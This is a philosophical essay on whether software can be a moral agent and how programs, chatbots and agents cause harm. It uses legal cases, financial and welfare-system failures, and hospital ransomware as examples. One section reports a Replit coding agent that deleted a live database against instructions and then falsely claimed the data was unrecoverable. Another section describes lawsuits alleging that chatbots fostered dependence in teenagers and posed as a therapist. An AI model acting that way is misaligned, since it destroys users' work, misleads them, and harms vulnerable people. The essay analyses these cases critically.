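Floridi and Sanders separate agency from responsibility, so they can treat a program as the source of harm without blaming it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, although for the dog the search is a game. Oedipus was the source of his father's death even though he had tried to avoid it. Floridi and Sanders call such sources "accountable", and reserve "responsible" for those who deserve praise or blame. This use of "accountable" is unusual, since most people would take it to mean that somebody can demand an explanation or compensation. They propose that operators repair, disconnect or delete a harmful program, which also does not require blaming it.

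They also suggest assessing an agent's behaviour without asking about its motives. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold, and evil if any action violates it. For an email filter, people could set a maximum percentage of messages that it may wrongly block or let through. A bank could set a similar limit for wrongly stopped payments. The test can be used without the word "evil", which is a strange description of a filter that blocks too many messages.

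Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, object that interactivity, autonomy and adaptability do not explain what makes an agent moral. They argue that a system bound by an algorithm can determine the means to a goal, but its designers have chosen the goal. They also hold that moral agency extends to every area of life, while present systems are competent in only one or a few. These are reasonable objections to calling the payment program a moral agent, but they do not show that it selected nothing. The bank chose the goal of preventing fraud, and the program chose to stop this payment as a means to it, which caused the tenant's loss. Employees such as the clerk also select means to goals that other people have set.

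### Moral entities that are not agents

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, defends a view much closer to the original objection. She takes from traditional moral philosophy five conditions for an event to count as an action:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act".
2. There is an outward, embodied event.
3. The internal states cause the outward event.
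4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect is on a patient, meaning someone who can be harmed or helped.

Johnson, the most prominent critic of the idea that computers are moral agents, thinks they can meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. She accepts that what computers do can harm or help people. Her examples include an offensive image on a screen, a signal that turns off a life-support machine, and a virus that reaches somebody's computer.

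To show what computers lack, Johnson describes two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires. Both think a woman called Mary is about to do something reprehensible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun. Only John shoots. The difference is that John formed an intending to act, which Johnson attributes to his freedom. She admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, but thinks morality makes no sense without it.

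One could reply that some computer systems, such as neural networks, also behave in ways that their programmers cannot determine. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether a computer's non-determinism resembles ours in the morally relevant way. That is a good reason not to assume that computers are free, but it does not support her stronger conclusion that computer systems "can never be" moral agents. If we cannot know whether they have the relevant kind of freedom, we cannot know that they lack it.

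Johnson denies that computers are morally neutral. Designers build them to respond to inputs in certain ways, and users use them for their own purposes, so the behaviour of designer, machine and user forms a single action. Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded. She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and injects a worm into them, learning which technique works best on each kind of machine. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but Johnson holds that they are related to it as the designer and soldiers are to the landmine. The program learns as they programmed it to, and they took a risk by releasing something they did not fully understand.

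This argument is convincing about blame, since people should not escape it by making their tools harder to predict. But unlike the landmine, which explodes under any sufficient weight, the worm program tries out techniques and picks among them. An engineer who wanted it to do less damage could therefore change how it picks. Johnson's account does not rule out this kind of selection, because a component of a human action can still have options of its own.

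Her deeper disagreement with Floridi and Sanders is over levels of abstraction. She rejects any level that separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it, at least when the question is whether the machine is a moral agent. Her wider view is clearly better for assigning blame. But to find out why the program stopped this payment and not the next one, an investigator would have to examine the program itself, since the engineers, the bank and its purposes were the same in both cases.

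### Whether a moral agent needs a body

DeBaets (2014) raises a different challenge in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, arguing that a moral agent must be physically embodied in some form. She thinks machines could probably become moral agents, and does not require them to be conscious or to have free will in any absolute sense. They would also need to learn, to have empathy, and to achieve the good by aiming at it rather than by chance.

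DeBaets gives two main reasons for requiring embodiment. The first is that a moral agent must have a real impact in the physical world. In her words, "morality cannot solely be virtual if it is to be real." The second is that embodiment gives an agent a concrete presence from which to act and lets it respond to the consequences of its decisions.

The payment program meets the requirement of real impact, because it left a tenant with less money. That requirement also helps to explain why the program's behaviour matters morally, while the same decision about imaginary payments in a test would not. The impact does not need to involve limbs or wheels, since Johnson counts even a change in the pixels on a screen as embodied behaviour.

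An agent needs feedback to respond to consequences, and a body is only one way to get it. A program could learn from customers' complaints or from a record of which payments turned out to be legitimate. If the bank gives it no such information, it will keep making the same mistake, which makes it a weaker candidate for moral agency and more likely to cause harm.

DeBaets also defines embodiment broadly. A system can decide in one place and act in another far away, and both the deciding and the acting can be spread over several locations, as in distributed computing. On this definition, a virtual agent that controls a bank account or a hospital's records may well have a remote or distributed body. Elsewhere, she describes robots as physically embodied, mobile computing systems, which suggests something closer to the ordinary meaning of "body". Her requirement excludes few of the programs that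 could hurt anyone if she means the broad sense. Her two reasons do not support a requirement in the narrow sense, because a program without limbs can affect people and learn from the results.

Her requirement of empathy may be harder for software to meet. She argues that an agent must recognise that others have their own thoughts and needs, and she suggests sensors for body language, signs of stress and tone of voice. A rescue robot should be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack. The payment program does not represent the tenant as someone with thoughts and needs. It has only an account number and a list of transactions, and it cannot detect that the tenant is frightened of losing her home. But this is a reason to expect the program to harm her without detecting the harm.

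None of DeBaets's four conditions therefore shows that a bodiless program cannot do harm. At most, they show that it cannot aim at the good and, for the same reason, cannot be wicked. She says that many machines that do not meet her conditions, including AI systems in financial markets, already act in ways whose effects are not necessarily benign. If she were right about the narrow kind of embodiment, the harm would remain, but the remedy that machine ethicists propose would have a problem, because nobody could turn a virtual agent into a moral one.

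### Language-model agents

When Floridi and Sanders wrote, their examples of software agents were email filters. An agent built on a language model, such as one that manages a user's bookings, is clearly interactive, since it reads messages and changes what it does in response. It can also take many steps without a new instruction. The system in *GenericAgent*, which chooses its own tasks while the user is away, is close to a textbook case of autonomy.

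Whether such agents are adaptable is less clear, for the same reason as with Menace. In most of them, the model's numerical parameters stay fixed during use, while the text it receives changes, including the conversation so far and any notes it has saved. If a user corrects the agent on Monday and it avoids the mistake on Tuesday, the user can accurately say that it adapted. An engineer who treats the saved notes as part of the agent's state can also accurately say that a fixed model received new input. Lassiter and Bent avoid having to choose between these descriptions by treating agency as a matter of degree, and three of their five dimensions correspond closely to interactivity, autonomy and adaptability.

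Johnson's test would give a different result. A language-model agent may write out a plan before it acts, and the plan may include the words "I intend to cancel the booking." Although this description of an intention may help determine what the agent does next, it does not show that the agent has an intending that arises from freedom, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that would.

Czyszczoń (2025) holds that most current applications are at Moor's implicit level. This view concerns whether a system represents moral considerations, which is a separate question from whether it meets Floridi and Sanders's three criteria. An agent can meet all three without representing any moral considerations. It could then choose among many actions, some of them harmful, without representing the people affected in its choice. For a harm-based argument, such an agent is more worrying than one that fails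 the criteria.

### Who answers for the harm

If software selects harmful actions but isn't to blame for them, perhaps nobody is. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to the summary of his argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible as computer technologies grow more complex and people are less able to directly control or intervene in what the technologies do. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, similarly asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour.

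A small case from Canada shows how a tribunal can avoid the gap. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket date, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt relied on the answer, bought full-price tickets, and applied for the refund within days. The airline refused, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

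In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took the argument to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

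The tribunal did not need to find an employee who had chosen the false words, or decide whether the chatbot had chosen them, because the duty of care belonged to Air Canada. The company gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have composed the answer or retrieved a sentence that somebody had written. The decision is therefore good evidence that a company can be liable for what its software tells a customer, even when the loss depends on the customer's own choice to buy, but it is not evidence about whether chatbots are agents.

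Negligence would not close the gap in every case. Suppose a company tests an agent thoroughly, limits what it can do and monitors it closely, but the agent still harms somebody in a way no reasonable person would have foreseen. The company has then arguably taken reasonable care, and a claim like Moffatt's would fail. A legislature could make the company pay anyway because it profits from the agent, but that rule would only decide who bears the cost, and there might still be nobody who deserves blame. This is uncomfortable, though no more so than other accidents that happen despite proper care, and blaming the program wouldn't help the victim.

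### Which claims a harm-based argument needs

A harm-based argument holds that a machine should have moral judgement because it could otherwise harm people. The argument works only if the machine can cause harm, because otherwise changing the machine would prevent none. The machine must also select what it does, because moral judgement is a way of selecting. A better switch can make an ordinary kettle safer, but moral judgement cannot, because a kettle, like a storm, does not select what it does.

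The argument does not depend on the machine being to blame. Parents teach a two-year-old not to hit other children long before they think she deserves punishment, and people train dogs not to bite. This teaching makes sense because the child or dog does things that hurt others and could learn to behave differently. If the payment program could take account of how a late rent payment affects a tenant, it might pass the case to a clerk. This gives the bank a reason to consider changing how the program selects actions, even if every complaint about the fee should go to the bank.

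The original objection can therefore be right about blame without affecting the argument. It would succeed only if programs did not cause harm, which even Johnson does not claim, or if they never selected anything, which is hard to maintain about software that people buy to make selections for them. But showing that programs cause harm and make selections does not show that giving them moral judgement is the best remedy. The bank could instead require a clerk to confirm every payment that the program proposes to stop.

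## Harm through payments, records and connected machines

The bank's program never touched the tenant, and her landlord was the one who charged her the 60 dollars. Someone could accept that the program caused the loss and still think it matters less than an injury from a robot because it was indirect. If that were right, the argument for machine ethics would hardly apply to virtual agents, which can hurt people only indirectly.

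### What makes a route indirect

People call a harm indirect for several reasons. Many causal steps may separate the first event from the loss. The victim may be far away, or the loss may come years later. Or someone or something else may carry out the last step, such as a device, an institution or another person who makes a choice.

Distance from the victim and dependence on someone else's actions often occur separately. A surgeon operating through a remote-controlled robot may be a thousand kilometres from the patient, but nobody would call a slip of the knife an indirect injury for that reason. A man who lies to a landlord about a tenant in the next room is close to his victim, yet the harm depends entirely on what the landlord does.

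Robots and virtual agents can cause harm through about the same number of steps. When a care robot drops a patient, its software calculates a position for the arm holding her, a controller turns the result into an electric current, and the current drives a motor that moves the arm. Now suppose a virtual agent on the hospital's network sends the wrong rate to an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein. The software calculates a number, the pump's controller turns it into a current, and the current drives a motor that pushes the drug into the patient. Describing either route in more detail would add steps, so the count does not separate robots from virtual agents. The arm is part of the robot and the pump is not part of the agent, but this difference in where each system ends does not make the patient any better off.

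It would also be strange to treat a harm as less serious for each causal step between the agent and the harm. If each step reduced the moral weight of an overdose by a tenth, a manufacturer could make a dangerous pump less objectionable by adding a relay between the software and the motor. Distance in time is no better a reason to discount harm. In Johnson's example, a landmine kills a child many years after the soldiers have gone home, and the delay does not make the death less bad.

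Indirectness can still be a sign of other things that matter, such as how foreseeable the harm was. A long route usually passes through circumstances that the people at the start cannot check. The bank's engineers could not know whether this tenant's landlord charges for late rent, but they could know that many landlords do. What they could foresee affects how much blame they deserve, and what a program can represent affects whether it could have taken the harm into account, but neither changes the size of the fee.

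The two kinds of mistake also differ in whether anyone has a chance to intervene. A patient falls in less than a second, while a cancelled appointment may sit in the diary for a week, where a receptionist can notice and restore it. The chance to intervene lowers the expected harm of each mistake, but total harm also depends on the number of mistakes. If a program wrongly cancels 1,000 appointments a year and staff catch 95 per cent of the errors, 50 patients still lose their appointments, whereas a robot that makes ten mistakes a year and gives nobody time to react hurts ten patients.

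Whether an institution offers a real chance to intervene depends on how it works. A landlord who reads each tenant's explanation before charging her a fee can stop the harm, but if his accounting software adds the fee automatically on the second of the month, there is about as little chance to intervene as with the motor in the pump.

### The blocked card

The rejection of Allen's credit card is the mildest of the recorded cases. Allen and colleagues report that a petrol pump rejected his card, so he drove to a second filling station, where a message told him to hand the card to the cashier. He telephoned the card company instead. He lost some time because a flag in the company's central computer had led a machine on a forecourt to refuse his card. The computer had evaluated his pattern of purchases, but Allen and colleagues do not explain how, so it may have applied a fixed rule about distance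 from home or something closer to selection.

On the comparative account, the computer's refusal harmed him very slightly, because he was worse off than if it had accepted the purchase. The harm stayed small because he could call the number on the back of the card and reach an employee with the authority to remove the flag. The same flag would have harmed a driver with an empty tank and no telephone much more.

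### Knight Capital

A fault in an order router on 1 August 2012 cost Knight Capital, an American brokerage, over 460 million dollars. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the fault in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

The router, called SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. It still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

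In July 2012, Knight set out to install new code on the router's eight servers so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one server, and nobody checked his work. When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete.

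Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally ended up with about 3.5 billion dollars of shares and sold about 3.15 billion dollars of others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses from these positions pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy.

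The main victim was therefore the company that ran the software, and through it the people who owned or worked for it. Other traders were affected too. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. The SEC found that some participants got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. These effects may partly cancel out across the market, but a buyer's gain did not compensate someone who sold too cheaply.

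Knight's staff had plenty of opportunities to intervene, but their main intervention increased the loss. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and included the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Senior employees saw a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and could not stop any orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

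The next day, Wallach and Allen's machine ethics blog, *Moral Machines*, linked to a newspaper report of the errant trades. *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, an article on trust and robot ethics, uses high-speed trading as its real-world example of an AI that perceives and acts in the world without a well-defined body.

The SMARS failure shows that software can cause harm without a body, but better judgement probably would not have prevented it. When SMARS worked properly, it did make selections, dividing orders according to what the market could absorb. The failure occurred in a loop that had lost its stopping condition because the count of shares already bought was missing. A moral evaluation of each child order would probably have found nothing wrong, since buying a few hundred shares for a customer is innocent.

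### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used an even simpler program and did far more harm to ordinary people. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used the scheme to claim back welfare payments that recipients had supposedly received in error. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's preface and overview, which explain how the calculation worked.

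Entitlement to benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only the total that an employer had reported for a longer period, often a whole year. The system compared this total with the income the person had declared. If the two differed and she did not explain why, it divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. If the average exceeded the amount she could earn before her benefit began to fall, the system treated her as overpaid and raised a debt.

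Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring that she is earning nothing. Her employer has reported 13,000 dollars for the year. The system averages this over 26 fortnights and records an income of 500 dollars in each, including the 13 in which she had none. It then calculates that the department overpaid her while she was out of work. She had confirmed the annual figure, which was accurate, with no warning that the system would average it.

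The government later refunded 746 million Australian dollars to some 381,000 people, an average of nearly 2,000 dollars each, and wrote off 1.751 billion dollars in debts. The department could collect money by deducting instalments from a current recipient's benefits, or by sending debt collectors to a former recipient or taking that person's tax refund. To take tax refunds, it issued garnishee notices, which order a third party to hand over money it owes to a debtor. The vast majority of these notices went out automatically, according to the extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

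The harm went beyond money. People spent weeks looking for payslips from employers that had closed, and the Commission found that the process traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money". It was also aware that a number of people with alleged debts had died by suicide. That does not establish the cause of any one death, but refunds years later clearly could not undo all the harm.

People were involved at every stage and mostly made matters worse. In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 avoided this problem by not mentioning averaging. A pilot implied that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, but the department went ahead. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that recipients would have to respond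 online. When tribunal members set aside individual debts because averaging did not prove them, the department corrected those cases but carried on with the rest. It stopped raising debts based on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it settled a case in the Federal Court.

The legal consequences have long outlasted the scheme. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved a further 475 million dollars in compensation on 23 June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, which works out at an average of 3,800 dollars each.

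Robodebt was automated but did not involve an agent. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, points out that it was "not technically an AI system". It had some rules for different circumstances, but its main calculation was a division that anybody could do on paper. It did hardly more selecting between actions than the kettle's circuit-breaker does. The people who chose averaging decided in advance what would happen to everyone whose figures did not match.

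The scheme shows that harm through an institution can be large and serious even when it is caused by entirely non-physical means. It is less clear whether the scheme supports giving machines moral judgement. The department had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, and its officers contacted recipients and employers before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, it sent out 20,000 notices a week, with the stated aim to "reduce (and preferably obviate)" human involvement on its side. Since the department removed human judgement, a defender of machine ethics could say that the system replacing it should have had some judgement of its own.

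But plenty of people in the department could see the problem. A Centrelink employee told a journalist that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients had already provided. Ministers who wanted savings and overlooked their own lawyers were unlikely to buy a program that would refuse to raise the debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) mostly recommended changes to institutions, including a clear way for people to have automated decisions reviewed.

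The harm in this case was also indirect, passing through many offices that each had the time and the power to stop it. Indirectness would usually be a reason to expect less harm, but the offices didn't do their job, so there is reason to blame more people.

### A database deleted by an agent

The harmful step in Knight's case and in Robodebt did not come from software that was working out what to do next. A much smaller incident from July 2025 comes closer. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose service lets people create programs by describing them. He reported that the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

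The agent wrote that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

The system was an agent by the ordinary engineering definition, because it had a range of commands available and no person or fixed rule had determined that it would issue this one. The human role came earlier, when Replit gave the agent access to the live database and relied on an instruction to keep it from using that access. The agent caused the harm directly, by sending a command that the database carried out.

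The loss was real but modest. Lemkin lost working time and some confidence in the product. The executives in the database probably lost nothing, and most may never have heard of the deletion. If it had been permanent, the harm would have depended on what the records were for. Rebuilding a list of sales contacts is tedious, but a clinic that loses its allergy records may give a patient a drug they are allergic to.

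This is the clearest case of agency so far, yet it did far less harm than Robodebt. A system's capacity for selection is evidently a poor guide to how much damage it can do, which depends more on what the system can reach, how many people rely on it and whether anyone can undo the result. The false message about recovery mattered because if Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up on restoring the data.

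### Bodily harm through hospital computers

The missing allergy record suggests how software could injure someone without a robot or even an infusion pump. The best evidence that this can happen comes from ransomware attacks on hospitals. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody can read them until the owner pays for the key. Criminals choose the target and the demand, and the program encrypts what it finds, so it is not an agent in the relevant sense. But a hospital that cannot open its records faces much the same problem whether criminals have locked them or a virtual agent has deleted them by mistake.

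In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay tried to measure the effect of ransomware attacks on patients. They compiled a database of attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 and linked it to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They then compared changes at the attacked hospitals with changes at hospitals that were not under attack.

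In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 25 per cent. This makes deaths hard to compare, because a hospital that turns ambulances away may be left with patients who are more or less ill than usual. McGlave and her colleagues therefore looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, since the attack could not have affected who was admitted. Their risk of dying in hospital rose by 35 to 41 per cent, from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimate that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the period.

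These estimates come from observational data, and the attacked hospitals may have differed from the others in ways the comparison does not capture. The count also leaves out patients with other insurance. Still, one would expect this result when doctors lose access to test results and medication lists, and it is better evidence than any single case.

In the best-known single case, ransomware disabled much of the University Hospital in Düsseldorf in September 2020, and the hospital stopped admitting emergency patients. An ambulance crew had to take a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away. Her treatment began about an hour late, and she died. Newspapers around the world described her death as possibly the first from a cyberattack.

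Prosecutors in Cologne investigated the attackers for negligent homicide. After about two months, they concluded that they could not show the delay had caused the patient's death, because she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway. If they were right, then on the comparative account the attack did not harm her by killing her, though it took away whatever small chance an earlier operation would have given her. It would be wrong to cite her as someone killed by software.

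The two findings are compatible. If an attack raises the risk of death by 35 to 41 per cent, then between 26 and 29 per cent of the deaths during it are additional ones (0.35 ÷ 1.35 and 0.41 ÷ 1.41). Without further information, any given patient who died would more likely than not have died anyway. An investigator who examined the deaths one by one could conclude that every patient would have died anyway and be right about most of them, yet dozens of people would still have died because of the attacks. The victims of harm through institutions are often hard to identify, and that difficulty is not evidence that nobody was harmed.

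Bodily injury is therefore possible without contact. Someone who thinks that only physical harm could justify machine ethics cannot exclude virtual agents with access to systems that patients depend on just because those agents lack a body. However, the worst documented cases involve criminals and simple malware rather than agents that misjudged what to do.

### One cent from each of ten million people

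Software can also divide a large loss among so many people that none of them feels it. If a program takes one cent from each of ten million bank accounts, it takes 100,000 dollars in all, but no account holder loses enough to make any difference to her life. It can therefore seem that the program has harmed nobody.

Derek Parfit discusses a similar puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). At first, a thousand torturers each have one victim, and each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference to the pain, but after a thousand turns the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, yet each torturer can say that he has made nobody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the harmless torturers.

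The torturers are plainly acting wrongly, and Parfit considers two explanations. One is that pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer slightly harms each of a thousand people. The other is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it would harm nobody by itself. On either explanation, the torturers cannot excuse themselves by saying that no single contribution made a perceptible difference.

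In Parfit's example, the torturers' contributions add up inside each victim, who ends the day in agony. The stolen cents add up only in the thief's account, and each victim ends the day one cent poorer, so the example does not show that the theft seriously harms anyone. The theft is wrong mainly because the money belongs to other people, which would be equally true if the program took the whole 100,000 dollars from one of them. Taking it all from one person would do much more harm, since she could lose her home.

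The theft becomes more like Parfit's case if other programs do the same. If a thousand programs each take one cent a day from the same accounts, every account holder loses 10 dollars a day, or 3,650 dollars a year. Each program's operator could truthfully say that his program takes less than 4 dollars a year from anyone. The same loss could come from programs that aren't criminal, such as shopping assistants that each add a negligible charge their makers regard as fair.

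Losing a single cent can matter when an institution reacts to it. Suppose one cent is taken from each of ten million bank accounts, and one account in a million has a balance of exactly zero. The missing cent overdraws ten accounts, and the bank charges each holder 30 dollars. Anyone who knew how banks treat overdrafts could have foreseen that some people would be charged, though not which ones.

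An agent that tries to avoid harm by evaluating its actions one at a time can miss this kind of harm. If it ignores losses below some threshold, it will approve each one-cent withdrawal, just as a check on the size of a single trade would have approved Knight's orders. To detect the harm, it would have to consider all its withdrawals together, and in the case of the thousand programs, it would also need to know what the other 999 were doing.

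## Harm through conversation

Suppose the tenant asks a chatbot about her 60-dollar late fee. It tells her that she may withhold next month's rent until her landlord refunds the money, which is false where she lives. She withholds the rent, and he evicts her. The chatbot controls no account, record or device, and it only wrote a few sentences. The tenant believed them and decided what to do, so someone could say that she lost her home through her own choice.

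That reply fails when words hurt a person without her acting on them. If the chatbot calls the tenant a parasite who deserves to sleep in the street, she may feel humiliated. If it threatens to send her bank statements to her employer, she may lie awake for a week. She doesn't choose either reaction, so the only question is how badly she is harmed. She may shrug off a single insult more easily because no person meant it, but months of abuse from a chatbot she relies on for company could make her ill. A threat is often worse than an insult, since she can't tell whether the program can carry it out.

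Threats and humiliation can also cause a loss through somebody's later decision, as in the eviction. The tenant may pay the program's operator to keep quiet, or her colleagues may avoid her after reading an insult that the program posted about her.

### When a choice breaks the causal chain

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of such decisions in *Causation in the Law*. They held that a person is not normally responsible for a harm if somebody else's "free, deliberate, and informed" act intervened. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, describes how the House of Lords relied on this principle in the case of a man who had supplied a drug to someone who died after taking it. The supplier had not caused the death, because the man who died had decided for himself to take the drug.

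According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré defends the principle by arguing that without it, people would have to share their successes and failures with everyone who made them possible. A student's exam result would belong equally to her parents, teachers and doctor. The principle also seems to match how people ordinarily think about causes, since Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for it in experimental psychology.

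However, the principle is about responsibility. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who defended it, denied that it was "a scientific theory about the universe" and accepted that human behaviour has causes that people can study. If the chatbot had told the tenant the correct rule, she would have paid her rent and kept her home. Showing that the chatbot's answer made this difference is nearly enough for a harm-based argument, which does not depend on blame.

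It is not quite enough that the harm would not have happened without the remark, because almost any remark can be a necessary condition of some disaster. If the chatbot recommends a café and a car hits the tenant on her way there, she would have been safe without the recommendation. The "adequate cause" theory, which the physiologist Johannes von Kries put forward in 1886, deals with this by counting something as a cause only if it significantly raised the probability of the outcome. The advice about rent did this, but the café recommendation did not. This limit suits machine ethics because a program can take account of a harm only if that harm is more likely given the information it has.

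### Choices that are not free or informed

The principle has exceptions even as a rule about responsibility. Williams held that a later person takes over responsibility only if he is old enough and of sound mind, fully knows what he is doing, and is not under pressure that the first person created.

The tenant did not fully know what she was doing, because the chatbot had misinformed her. When one person deceives another, it is natural to say that the deceiver caused what the other did. The chatbot may not have intended to deceive the tenant, but she was just as misinformed as if it had. Jake Moffatt was also misinformed when he bought full-price tickets in reliance on what Air Canada's chatbot told him.

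Expert advice works in a similar way. A patient usually follows her doctor's advice because she cannot check it herself, so if the advice is bad, her decision is badly informed. A chatbot has no medical licence, but it can write like a doctor, and a user who has had a hundred correct answers from it has some reason to trust the next one. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes gives her a reason to be careful, but she cannot tell from it which answers are wrong.

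Manipulation is harder to fit into the formula. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses an English case in which a man spent months making his victim doubt his own sanity, then encouraged him to drink heavily in the hope that he would die. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, reasoning that the victim's decision to drink was not informed because he did not know what his companion intended. The article argues that this is strained, since the victim knew what he was drinking. It favours Feinberg's reply to Hart and Honoré, on which a person can cause somebody else's voluntary act. The more the act could be expected, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. It also matters how far the first person's influence explains the act, and how far the second person's character does.

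This approach suits chatbots better than a yes-or-no test does, because a conversation that lasts for months can change the person making the choices. A chatbot that agrees with everything a lonely man writes may gradually push him strongly towards something he would never have considered. In the English case, though, the manipulator's intention also counted heavily against him, and there is no need to assume a chatbot has one. If a swindler operates the chatbot, his intention counts just as it would if he wrote the messages himself.

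Age and soundness of mind are simpler in principle. An adult who encourages a 14-year-old's decision still bears responsibility for it, and the same is true if the person deciding is delusional. A chatbot often has no reliable information about a user's age, although the company can ask for it. Signs of delusion are more likely to appear in the messages. If a man writes that his neighbours have put a microphone in his wall, a reply that treats this as fact makes him more likely to confront them.

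### The lawsuits

Families have brought many of these issues to court since 2024, mostly in the United States. The best-known early case is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to fictional characters. She alleged that he became emotionally dependent on one of the chatbots and withdrew from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. According to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*, she also told Congress that the chatbot had presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist.

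The case did not reach a verdict. In January 2026, the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle it and four others (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The Florida filing described a settlement "in principle", and the parties did not disclose its terms (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). The agreement does not establish that the allegations were true. Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from holding back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, and by October 2026 it was bankrupt, according to Harrison Dupré (2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

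In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In Raine v. OpenAI, they alleged that ChatGPT had become his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse of its product. It is unclear how far the case had progressed by late 2026, but one San Francisco judge is handling a coordinated group of Californian suits against OpenAI, according to the Swedish business site Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families there as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

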